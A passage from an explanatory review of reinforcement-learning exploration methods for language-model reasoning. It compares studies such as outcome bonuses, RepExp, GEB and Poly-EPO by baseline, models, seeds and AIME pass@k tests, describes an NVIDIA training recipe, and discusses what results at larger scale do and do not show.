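| Song and colleagues (outcome bonuses) | Same group size | GRPO | Qwen and Llama, three seeds | AIME 2025 | Pass@1 to pass@32 |
| Tuyls and colleagues (RepExp) | Extra processing of hidden states | GRPO and Unlikeliness | One Qwen model in training, three seeds | AIME 2024 | Pass@1 to pass@256 |
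| Li and colleagues (GEB) | Same data | DPO | One Qwen model in mathematics | AIME 2025 | Pass@16 |
| Orney and colleagues (Poly-EPO) | Extra compute for a judge | GRPO and an added diversity bonus | One Qwen model in mathematics | Recent competitions | Pass@k and majority voting |

None of these studies meets all six conditions. Song and colleagues come closest, with three seeds, two model families and a test newer than their models. But they compared their bonuses only with GRPO, and 32 attempts may be too few to reveal rare solutions.

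### Larger systems

Laboratories have disclosed some ways to encourage exploration without a novelty bonus. Liu and colleagues describe an NVIDIA recipe that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, and periodically resets the reference model. The recipe also lets an update raise a token's probability by a larger factor than it can lower it, which gives rare tokens more room to become more likely.

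The experiments in this dispute mostly used models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, so they do not establish a limit on what the strongest systems can solve. In November 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to what Sophie Huiberts calls the two big open problems in optimisation (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, 2026). Such results show that trained systems can find solutions that people had sought for decades, but not how much of that ability came from pre-training, exploration during reinforcement learning or search at test time.
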